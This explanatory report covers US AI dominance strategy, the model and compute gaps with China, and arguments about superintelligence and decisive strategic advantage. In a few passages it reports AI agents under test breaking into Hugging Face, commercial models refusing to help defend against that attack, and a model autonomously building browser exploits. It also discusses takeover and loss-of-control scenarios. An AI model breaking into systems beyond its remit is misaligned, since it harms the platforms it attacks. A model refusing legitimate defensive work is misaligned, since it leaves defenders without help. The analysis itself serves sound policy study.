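# AI dominance: who gains from it, and how competition in AI shapes national strategy

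## The claims and the terms they use

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), its strategy for artificial intelligence (AI). President Donald Trump wrote in the preamble that national security requires the United States "to achieve and maintain unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Dominance in this sense is a lead large and lasting enough to let its holder set terms for others. Trump had already set this aim in January 2025, when he signed an order citing the need to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", according to Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025).

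Three officials signed the plan's introduction: Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser; David Sacks, his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, his national security adviser. They compared the contest to the space race and argued that whichever country has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set the world's technical standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They also promised well-paid jobs and a higher standard of living for all Americans. These benefits would go to different people, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

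### Four claims about an AI lead

The claim closest to the plan's title, "Winning the Race", is that an AI lead strengthens the American state. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio hold it, as do most of the trade groups quoted in the White House's *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). Vivek Chilukuri, who directs the technology programme at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, accepts part of it. In CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), an annotated edition of the plan, he wrote that the country already leads or has leverage almost everywhere in AI and should extend that advantage. But he saw a tension between calling for dominance in public and asking allies to build on American technology. Foreign governments already worry about their dependence on American cloud providers and fear that Washington will use digital dependence as leverage, as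 it has used trade. If he is right, a country gains less power from its lead the more loudly it advertises it, because customers who expect pressure look for other suppliers.

Whether a lead in AI makes Americans better off is a separate question. The Soviet Union matched the United States in nuclear weapons while its citizens stayed much poorer. Kratsios and his co-signatories wrote that AI would complement Americans' work and not replace it. Yet the same plan has federal agencies study job displacement and wages and pilot rapid retraining, which is sensible if nobody yet knows what AI will do to jobs. In *Power and Progress* (2023), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson argue from history that new machines raised most people's living standards only where workers had enough power to claim a share of the gains. People can also benefit from a technology that foreigners invented.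 The administration's own web summary of *America's AI Action Plan* credits growth and jobs to the *uses* of technology, so a case for leading has to show what Americans would gain from being first that they would not gain from using AI developed abroad.

Critics of the plan make a third claim, that an AI lead mostly enriches and empowers a small group of owners, executives and officials spread over several countries. Chilukuri makes a similar claim when he warns of "a few large companies becoming gatekeepers to the AI ecosystem". A day after the plan appeared, Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported complaints that it favoured large technology companies. Supporters also treat concentration as a danger, but they disagree with critics about whether regulation prevents or causes it. Vice President J.D. Vance told a summit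 in Paris in February 2025 that onerous regulation would "unfairly benefit incumbents", since big firms can afford lawyers and new ones cannot. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for small technology companies, also praised the plan, though its praise appears in a selection published by the White House.

The remaining claim is that rivalry leaves governments no choice but to race. Trump relied on it on 21 May 2026, when he called off the signing of an order on advanced AI because he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" (*Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing*, binarybreakaway newsletter, 2026). Kratsios told the United Nations Security Council in September that governments should avoid new international structures that could constrain innovation. Senator Bernie Sanders rejects the premise. He and Representative Greg Casar proposed a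 ban on the most powerful kind of AI (*AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, Roll Call, 2026), and in December he urged Congress to pause advanced AI altogether. Trump's own conduct suggests that governments have more choice than he implied. On 2 June the White House issued a revised order with a mild check on AI companies, a voluntary programme that gives federal agencies access to some new models 30 days before release.

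Each claim can be true while others are false. A lead in AI might strengthen the state and enrich a few hundred people without changing household incomes. Two governments might be unable to escape a race that makes both countries worse off. Even if a lead brings great power, racing may be avoidable, depending on what the rival would do if one side slowed down and whether either could check what the other was doing. The claims therefore need different evidence. For example, a count of American data centres helps in assessing national capacity but is almost no help in determining who collects the profits.

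### How a model is made and run

Most of the dispute concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A large language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text, split into fragments called tokens, and computes a probability for every token that might come next. These probabilities depend on the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions or even trillions of numbers that set how strongly each step of the calculation affects the following ones.

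Training finds good values for those numbers, the parameters, which start out random. The computer runs a passage of real text through the model, compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to make the correct token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers then train the model further on human judgments of its answers and on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result. This second stage turns a text predictor into an assistant or an agent, which is a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Running the finished model is called inference and does not change the parameters. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next.

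Compute is the computing power that training and inference use. As a rule of thumb, training a model of standard design takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, and inference takes about 2 × N operations per token. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, modest by the standards of 2026, needs roughly 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train. That would take about 500 years on a single chip that sustains 400 trillion operations a second, or 18 days on ten thousand such chips.

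Inference takes far less computation than that, at 140 billion operations a token, but the total becomes large when hundreds of millions of people use the model every day. So a country's stock of chips limits both how capable a model its developers can train and how many workers, firms or soldiers can use one. Access to that stock is uneven even inside the United States. Kratsios and his colleagues conceded in the plan that anyone who wants large-scale compute must often sign long contracts with hyperscalers, the few companies that own the biggest data centres, on terms that most academics and many start-ups cannot afford.

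A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. OpenAI and Anthropic, two American companies, build such models and keep the weights private. Customers use the models over the internet, so the company, or a government with authority over it, can cut off their access.

An open-weight model works differently, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with enough hardware can download and run them. Nobody can withdraw a copy that a user already has. The plan's authors listed practical advantages: a start-up does not depend on a closed supplier, and a hospital or ministry can keep sensitive data on its own machines. They also saw "geostrategic value" in open models, which could become standards in business and research worldwide. Caleb Withers, a researcher at CNAS, added that Chinese open-weight models were at that time ahead of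 American ones in both capability and use. (Strictly, "open-source" should mean that the developer also releases the training code and information about the data. Many models that carry the name are only open-weight.)

### Chips and the AI stack

No country makes the most advanced AI chips alone. Nvidia, in California, designs most of them. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures them using lithography machines, which print circuit details a few billionths of a metre wide onto silicon. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the machines used in the most advanced processes, and it buys their mirrors from Zeiss, in Germany. The chips also need stacks of very fast memory, which come mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung, in South Korea. Japanese firms supply many of the chemicals and much of the other equipment. Each firm has spent decades and many billions of dollars on its speciality, so even a determined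 government with money cannot replace one of them in a year or two. Governments have therefore come to treat these firms as sources of leverage.

Chips are one layer of what officials and analysts call the AI stack. From bottom to top, the layers are minerals and energy, chips, cloud companies that rent out computing, models, and the devices and applications that people use. A country can be strong in one layer and weak in another, so saying it is "ahead in AI" means little unless the speaker names the layer. In its summary of the plan, the White House claims American leadership in data centres, computing hardware and models, but complains that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid.

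### AGI, superintelligence and "super intelligence"

Two further terms describe what AI may become. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence, written as one word, is AI far more capable than any human in nearly every field. Developers disagree on where each begins, and there is no agreed test for either. Many of them expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AI that can do AI research could help to build its own successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in late 2026 that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control of that process if nothing constrains it. Giella (2026) quoted the warning in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, a *Newsweek* article mainly about a different use of almost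 the same word.

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that directs federal departments to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". He said the technology had outgrown the old name. The order changes only the vocabulary. The law firm Wiley Rein explained in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that existing statutes, regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording, and that the order uses the existing legal definition of AI for SI: a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that humans set. That definition covers even an email spam filter. Trump also gave Kratsios 60 days to draft a new legal definition (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026).

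Official use has been inconsistent since then. Giella found both labels on the State Department's page about Pax Silica, an American initiative to secure the AI supply chain, and in an Energy Department announcement of research awards. Governor Gavin Newsom told California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu predicted that Congress would also keep using that term, except when referring to a model at or near real superintelligence.

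The overlap does some harm to public argument. Sanders means machines far beyond human ability when he calls for a ban on superintelligence, but a federal grant for "super intelligence" may pay for ordinary data analysis. After meeting President Xi Jinping of China in November, Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but had not gone into a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). That account alone doesn't show whether they talked about a future danger or the whole industry.

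### A short chronology

In July 2017, China's government published a national plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022, the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. At the end of November, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which brought language models to a mass public. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that came close to the best American models in mathematics and programming. The White House plan followed in July. Trump and Xi met three times in 2026. Trump's visit to China on 13–15 May was the first by an American president in nine years (Fudan University, 2026). The Chinese foreign ministry said afterwards that the two governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The leaders met again in September and on 19 November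 in Shenzhen, where they parted warmly but left their dispute over AI chips unresolved, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026).

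## What dominance means and how large the American lead is

A country has a lead in AI when it is ahead on some measure, such as test scores or the number of chips. It has dominance when that lead lets it set terms for others, which requires that they need what it supplies and have no good substitute. Lock-in goes further, because others cannot close the lead.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face's staff first asked closed commercial models for help, but the models refused because of their safety rules. The staff then ran GLM 5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), on their own machines and contained the attack. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research firm Rhodium Group, uses the case to explain the appeal of open-weight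 models. The case also shows how a lead differs from dominance. The best closed models scored higher than GLM 5.2, but their makers could not control how Hugging Face responded to the attack, because a model nearly as good was free to download.

Companies seem unlikely to get locked in to one model supplier, for a similar reason. Goujon and colleagues point out that a company can change its model supplier far more easily than its hardware, and that many companies already use several models.

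The United States is hard to classify under these definitions because it is months ahead in models but trains them on chips from foreign factories. TSMC alone has more than eleven times as much capacity for chips below 7 nanometres, the most advanced kind, as Huawei and its manufacturing partner SMIC have at 7 nanometres. While TSMC's factories supply American companies, the United States has a lead, and some dominance over countries that cannot get such chips elsewhere, but it doesn't have lock-in. If a war or blockade closed the Taiwanese factories, American data centres would keep running but could grow only much more slowly, and China's weaker domestic production would start to matter more. Even chip factories on American soil depend partly on China, which supplies more than 5% of the equipment and materials they buy, according to *New report shows US chip industry’s reliance on China*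 (Ruberry, 2026).

### The gap in models

Analysts usually measure the gap in models by how long ago the leader's models first reached the score of the follower's best model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that keeps a common scale from year to year. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. By 3 December Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368.

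The lag depends a good deal on the day it is measured. It was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by one day every day after that. The next strong Chinese release could cut it immediately. Earlier releases don't show a steady trend either. DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days behind the frontier, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out 95 days behind.

Other general measures give slightly longer lags. On the Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests, the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026, up from an earlier average of three. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares models by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of attempts, measured in hours of skilled human work, and puts the lag at 4.4 months. Mozilla also estimates that this length doubles every 3.9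 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. At those rates open models would catch up in less than a year, though trends fitted to a few models often don't last.

The gap is wider on harder or less familiar work. In cybersecurity, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's cyber index, scores about as well as closed models did six to seven months earlier, a result Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that October. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. Developers can train on public questions, by accident or on purpose, which raises a model's score without making the model more useful. The secret tests are therefore the better guide,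 and Raschka's three months probably understates the lag. The writer Dan Wang puts the American lead at six to nine months in *America and China*, a November 2026 essay in Freedom Frequency. He gives no method, but his range fits the secret tests and the cyber results better than the headline indices do.

A country half a year behind in AI can still have very capable models. In an offline experiment described by Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, Epoch's researchers gave GLM-5.3 the published security fixes for Firefox, a browser with more than 200 million users. Without human input, the model used the fixes to find the underlying flaws and built attacks on six recent versions, at about $1,000 each. The researchers could not repeat this with Chrome. American models could have found such flaws months earlier, but that does little to help a defender whose software has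 them.

Most of these figures compare open models with closed ones, which is only a stand-in for comparing China with the United States. Chinese companies also sell closed models, and if one of those is better than Kimi, the national gap is smaller than Raschka's figure. China leads in open-weight models. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier, nearly three months further back than Kimi. Goujon and colleagues compared the two countries directly using Epoch's index and found that Chinese models had trailed by three to fourteen months since 2023.

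All these comparisons also leave out models that the public cannot use. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. Axios reported in November 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold models far more powerful than their public ones, so the American lead in capability may be longer than any public ranking shows. Chinese laboratories may be holding models back too, and outsiders cannot measure either side's unreleased models. A laboratory cannot win foreign customers with a model it has not released, but it can use that model to speed up research, which might matter more in the end.

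It is also unclear how much of China's progress depends on American models. Some Chinese developers use distillation, training a model on the answers of a stronger one, which costs far less than making the same advances from scratch. If American companies stopped this, the gap might widen, but Goujon and colleagues say that nobody can judge by how much without better information about who is buying the answers.

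### The gap in compute

The American lead in compute is much larger. Epoch AI traces chips mainly through customs records, which works because manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan before shipping them to buyers. Bogaart and colleagues report that about 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). China's share is higher by number of chips, at about 18%, but it relies on weaker chips, partly because of American export controls.

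Epoch's shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, which is also Wang's figure. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) puts it at nine to one. Either gap affects what developers can build. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, reportedly told investors in May 2026 that the largest American models used 800 billion parameters for each token, while Chinese developers were limited to tens of billions. A developer that can use only 80 billion does a tenth as much computation on each token, and has less computing power to spare for experiments that fail.

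Model rankings don't measure how many users a country's chips can serve, since a model gets the same test score whether a thousand people can use it or a hundred million. Publishing a model's weights partly overcomes a developer's limited supply of chips. It could spread Kimi K3 well beyond the computers that Moonshot controls, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, but anyone who runs a copy still needs chips.

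Parrack argues that the real American advantage is therefore the lead in compute, and that a lead of a few months in research matters much less. As AI systems do more of the work, a country can more directly use its chips to add researchers and other workers, by running more copies of those systems. This argument seems right for tasks that AI can already do alone, but weaker where progress is limited by factories, laboratories or people. Parrack also considers the objection that China might pool its chips while American chips stay divided among competing companies. A national total covers the chips owned by all of a country's firms, and no single laboratory or government can use them all.

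Customs records also have gaps. They show where a chip arrived but not who uses it, and Chinese developers rent servers in other countries. They also miss smuggled chips or record them in the wrong place. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. American cloud companies spend hundreds of billions on data centres, so a hidden $3 billion of servers from this route alone could not close the gap with the United States.

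Customs records don't show the chips that Huawei makes and sells inside China. Goujon and colleagues estimate that in 2027 China could make the processors for about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend AI chips if most of them come out faulty, and for more than 6 million if production goes well and Huawei uses half of its advanced capacity for AI. Nvidia shipped 6 million of its Blackwell chips in the year to the third quarter of 2025, and was expanding quickly. Each Ascend also needs high-bandwidth memory, a very fast type that the United States no longer lets suppliers sell to China, and Chinese firms have yet to prove that they can make enough of it. A large American lead in compute looks safe for the next year or two, but after that it depends on how much Chinese factories improve their production.

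### The whole stack

A country might lead in models and compute and still depend on others for much of the rest of the AI stack. Goujon and colleagues tried to measure this by scoring eight layers of the stack from 0 (dependent) to 4 (dominant). They compared China with a "G7+" group consisting of the United States, Canada, Britain, Japan, the whole European Union, South Korea, Taiwan, Norway, Australia, Mexico and Israel.

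For most products, the score is the group's share of world production multiplied by four. The G7+ makes 86% of the machines that deposit thin films on chips from chemical vapour, so it scores 3.4 for them. Goujon and colleagues averaged ten such scores to get 3.5 for chipmaking equipment. They then averaged that with the scores for chip materials (3.7), older kinds of chip (2.0), the most advanced chips (3.6) and memory (3.1), which gave the G7+ 3.2 for semiconductors. They assigned production to the country where it takes place, or to the country of the company's headquarters when they lacked that information. In a few layers, they added the size of the home market or a measure of technical ability.

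| Layer | United States | Other G7+ | G7+ together | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| Energy | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.6 |
| Semiconductors | 0.7 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 3.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| AI models | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Connectivity (telecoms networks) | 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Connected devices | 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
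| Applications and services | 2.9 | 0.2 | 3.1 | 0.8 |

On its own, the United States beats China in three of the eight layers, including semiconductors, where the margin is only a tenth of a point. With its partners, it leads in four layers and ties China in models.

The American score for semiconductors is surprisingly low because none of its five parts covers chip design, where Nvidia and other American firms are strongest, and because Goujon and colleagues count an Nvidia chip made in a Taiwanese factory as Taiwanese. So 0.7 is a fair measure of what American factories could supply in an emergency, but it understates American influence over the industry. An average can also hide the lack of something essential. The G7+ makes all of the lithography machines in the index, and a chipmaker that cannot get one cannot make up for it with a good supply of cleaning machines.

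The tie in models also needs careful interpretation, because China's score of 2.7 reflects how widely developers adopt its models as well as how good the models are. Goujon and colleagues combined test scores with downloads from Hugging Face, where Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 and American models 31%. Nobody can download a closed model, so the count leaves out all of OpenAI's and Anthropic's business with closed models. Goujon and colleagues also report that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American.

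Electricity is China's clearest advantage among the inputs to a data centre. Goujon and colleagues estimated that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres at no more than $80 per megawatt-hour, after meeting expected growth in other demand. That is more than twice the American figure, partly because China's coal plants now stand idle more than half the time. But Huawei's main AI system uses about 2.5 times as much electricity as Nvidia's for the same computation. If that ratio lasts, China's spare power would support as much computation as roughly 110 gigawatts of data centres with American chips. That would still be enough to match the United States if China had the chips, but it currently has too few to use its spare power, whereas American companies are short of electricity for the chips they have.

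Industrial robots are an exception to China's strength in devices. China scores 1.3 for them and the G7+ 2.5, whereas for drones China scores 3.8 and the G7+ 0.2. The robot scores cover the supply of machines and the size of their market, so they don't measure how well factories in either place use AI. They also cover an established industry, and Goujon and colleagues expect China to have an edge in newer kinds of robot, such as humanoids, because its makers of parts and finished devices work close together and can change a design quickly.

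Grouping the allies changes the result most in semiconductors, where their combined score is more than four times the American one. The alliance comes close to dominance there, since China cannot buy the most advanced machines anywhere else, but no member can use that lead alone. The United States can deny China a Dutch lithography machine only if the Dutch government agrees or gives way to pressure. Congress is considering a bill, the MATCH Act, that would force the Netherlands and Japan to restrict the repair of controlled machines in Chinese factories, which suggests that its supporters don't expect both countries to do so voluntarily. Goujon and colleagues justify the grouping by the members' shared interest in secure supplies, but they write that trade disputes leave little room for coordination today. China scores lower in several layers, but its government can decide alone how to use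 the capabilities it has. Goujon and colleagues consider it the only country with a credible path to supplying most of the stack by itself.

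## Whether the first to build superintelligence could dominate the rest

A lead of a few months gives American companies little power over customers who can download a model nearly as good. Several influential writers expect that to change once AI can improve itself so quickly that whoever is even slightly ahead at the time could gain power over everyone else. The usual name for this outcome, a "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). A country, company or group has one when its lead in technology and other resources is "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This goes much further than what the White House means by dominance, because the holder could impose its will on all its rivals even if they joined forces.

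Bostrom thought the first to build superintelligence would likely gain a decisive advantage if AI passed quickly from human level to far beyond it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, based a policy proposal on this idea in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected AGI by about 2027, argued that "a lead of mere months could be decisive", and wanted the United States to get there before China. In the same year Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed an "entente" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would keep advanced chips from its adversaries, gain military superiority through AI, and offer other countries a share of the benefits if they joined. Amodei hoped this would lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls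 such views the dominance doctrine.

The argument has five premises:

1. AI speeds up AI research, so that each advance brings the next one sooner.
2. Rivals cannot copy the results in time.
3. The leader can turn more capable AI into military or economic superiority.
4. Rivals do not stop the leader first.
5. The leader controls its own AI.

Complete domination requires all five premises to be true, so moderate doubts about each add up. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, all five would have about a 17% chance of being true. Amodei's version requires less, since his coalition needs a clear lead over its adversaries but not the ability to defeat everyone. Even a 17% chance of world domination would be enough reason for governments to take the argument seriously.

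### AI that does AI research

The best public evidence on the first premise comes from the AI companies, and it is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. In October they completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents did much better at watching training runs for problems (79%) than at writing the code that serves models to users (25%). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so the rise doesn't measure ability alone. OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would sacrifice to keep using agents, and the median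 answers were 30% of the team's computing power or 40% of its people.

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, and Google's internal index of model capability kept rising at its earlier rate. But a month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, in an interview reported by The News International.

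OpenAI's and Google's figures can both be right, because finishing more tasks doesn't speed up a whole project by the same amount. If agents did a share *p* of the work instantly, research would go 1/(1 − *p*) times as fast. Automating half of it would only double the speed, and a tenfold gain would require automating 90%. OpenAI's agents are well short of that, since their 46% success rate is on tasks that researchers chose to give them, and the researchers presumably keep the hardest work for themselves. Chips also limit how fast experiments can run, however quickly an agent writes the code. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports a claim that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its people work, but that output wouldn't triple the rate of progress if much of it consists of routine runs. OpenAI itself says that "humans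 are still central to AI development", as Udinmwen (2026) noted in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws a more sceptical conclusion from the same company data. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete by how long they take humans. Naam calculated that METR's trend implied the best models of September 2026 could complete tasks of 26.7 hours at an 80% success rate. That is 133 times his estimate of about 12 minutes for real work inside OpenAI. An 80% threshold is a harsh test of a tool that can easily try again, and some of the tasks people give to agents may be impossible for anyone. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to base forecasts of research speed directly on test scores.

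Progress may be faster at Anthropic. Naam writes that METR examined the company's internal data and found that its models were accelerating AI progress, but that Anthropic made METR redact the most compelling evidence. METR's tests of public models also suggest that AI is accelerating AI progress. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that models' AI research abilities are getting harder to measure. AI already helps with AI research, and increasingly so, but no company has publicly shown that it makes research several times faster.

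Suppose AI makes AI research ten times faster, and two laboratories are three months apart. The leader's AI becomes good enough to produce this speed-up on 1 January, and the follower's does on 1 April. In those three months the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in thirty months at the old pace, roughly the difference between the models of June 2024 and those of December 2026. From April both laboratories move at the new speed. The follower is still three months behind, but the gap between their models' capabilities is now ten times as large. *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, an essay about countries that adopt AI late, compares this to cyclists in the Tour de France, who spread out on a descent even though the time between them stays the same.

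The lead can also disappear quickly. If the leader runs out of chips or good ideas, a follower moving at ten times the old speed covers those thirty months of progress in three months. The leader would have to use its advantage soon or stop others from catching up.

### Whether rivals could copy the result

Copying an advance has usually been easier than making it. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives the example of o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before it answers. OpenAI published a chart showing that the model did better when it used more computation on each answer, and that hint alone made such systems much easier to reproduce. Rivals can also train their own models on the outputs of any model that a company sells access to, and take apart any chip or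 robot they manage to buy.

Stealing the leader's model could be even faster. The weights of a model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, fit on a portable drive. But a thief with a seventh of the leader's compute could run only about a seventh as many copies of the model to do research. The United States' lead in chips therefore probably protects it better than secrecy does.

Open-weight models also make a large gap less likely. A leader that wanted to dominate would keep its best model private, but a follower that publishes a good one brings every other follower up to its level. This keeps the field close together while progress is steady. It would help much less after a tenfold speed-up, because a model published three months behind the leader would then trail by what used to be thirty months of progress.

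A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, thinks that leaks would mostly stop once AI did the research. No human would know the important secrets, no human spy could join a company staffed by AI systems, and preventing those systems from leaking would be easier than silencing an industry of people. On this view, even a small nation could outgrow the rest of the world if it had a big enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. This is a serious argument, but it assumes that the leader's AI systems follow its instructions.

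Secrecy is also expensive, because a company that keeps its best model to itself gives up the revenue that would pay for the next one. American companies compete with each other for customers abroad, and Forethought points out that Washington would have to block many profitable sales to prevent copying. A leader could plausibly hold back sales for a few months, but doing so for several years seems unlikely unless a government took control of the industry.

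### Nuclear weapons and military superiority

Aschenbrenner claimed the military advantage from superintelligence would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". He imagined superhuman hacking, billions of drones, sensors good enough to transform missile defence, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* describes the fear of a "wonder weapon" that would overwhelm any enemy system, and quotes a comparison with the Conquistadors' advantage over the Aztecs.

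Nuclear weapons are the hardest test of this claim. A nuclear state deters attack if enough of its weapons would survive a surprise strike to devastate the attacker in return, which strategists call a second-strike capability. To overcome this deterrent, the first to build superintelligence would have to destroy nearly all the weapons at once or intercept nearly all those launched in reply.

The Stanford political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could make either possible. In his chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he writes that an attacker would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stores at the same time, in an operation that nobody can rehearse. For example, if a country has 300 separate weapons and each attack on one succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the rest, the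 chance of destroying all 300 is about 5%, and on average three survive. An attacker would need a success rate of 99.99% to have a 97% chance of destroying them all, and could not check that rate beforehand.

The defender can also make the attacker's task harder, often at low cost. Fearon's suggestions include:

- decoys, which multiply the objects that an attacker or a missile shield must track;
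- command systems with no connection to outside networks, and codes printed on paper;
- missiles that change course at random, since even a superintelligence cannot predict a coin toss it has no information about;
- small nuclear devices hidden in advance on the seabed or inside the adversary's own territory.

Russia has already been developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worries about American missile defence. Fearon also points to North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion. It has kept its nuclear programme despite American superiority in weapons and wealth. He concludes that AGI would give its owner only limited leverage over a nuclear state.

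One objection is that countermeasures take time. Miles Brundage, in another chapter of the Perry World House volume, notes that the Cold War balance settled only after a long period of thought, spending and diplomacy, whereas AI could transform the strategic situation within weeks or months. But the attacker also needs time, because even a perfect interceptor design is useless until factories have built thousands of interceptors, and the defender's submarines are already at sea. Production delays seem to help the defender more, at least at first. Cyberattacks are the main exception, because they need no factories.

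A deeper objection is that people cannot guess what a superintelligence could do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that when we speculate about how one might disarm a nuclear power, we may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to an AI that could control the minds of generals. But he replies that we cannot compare policies if we may imagine any ability at all, and that nobody could safely trust even their own government with such powers. These abilities may still be possible, but the case for racing can't rest on them, because they would be almost as frightening even if one's own side had them.

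Fearon's argument applies to fewer countries than it may seem to, because only nine states have nuclear weapons and they would risk using them only over something vital. Azerbaijan's early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and a leader in AI might win similar wars against states without nuclear weapons, or take territory that a nuclear state would not risk nuclear war to defend. The leader could be the strongest military power in history and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, since China, Russia or the United States could refuse its demands.

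### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also get far ahead without fighting, by growing faster. Suppose it starts with a quarter of world output, about the American share today, and grows 20% a year while the rest of the world grows 3%. Its output starts at one third of everyone else's combined. To reach 90% of the world total, it must produce nine times as much as everyone else, so the ratio has to rise 27-fold. The ratio grows by a factor of 1.20/1.03, or about 1.165, each year, so this takes ln 27 / ln 1.165, or about 22 years. At 50% growth, it takes about nine years.

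If the growth spreads, the leader's share stops rising once the rest of the world grows as fast.

| Leader's growth per year | Years to reach 90% of world output if the rest stays at 3% | Leader's final share if the rest matches its growth after five years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22 | 42% |
| 50% | 9 | 69% |

Even partial spread of the leader's technology would greatly delay its dominance. If the leader's economy grows 20% a year and everyone else's grows 15%, the leader needs 77 years to reach 90% of world output. These growth rates are far outside experience, and Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

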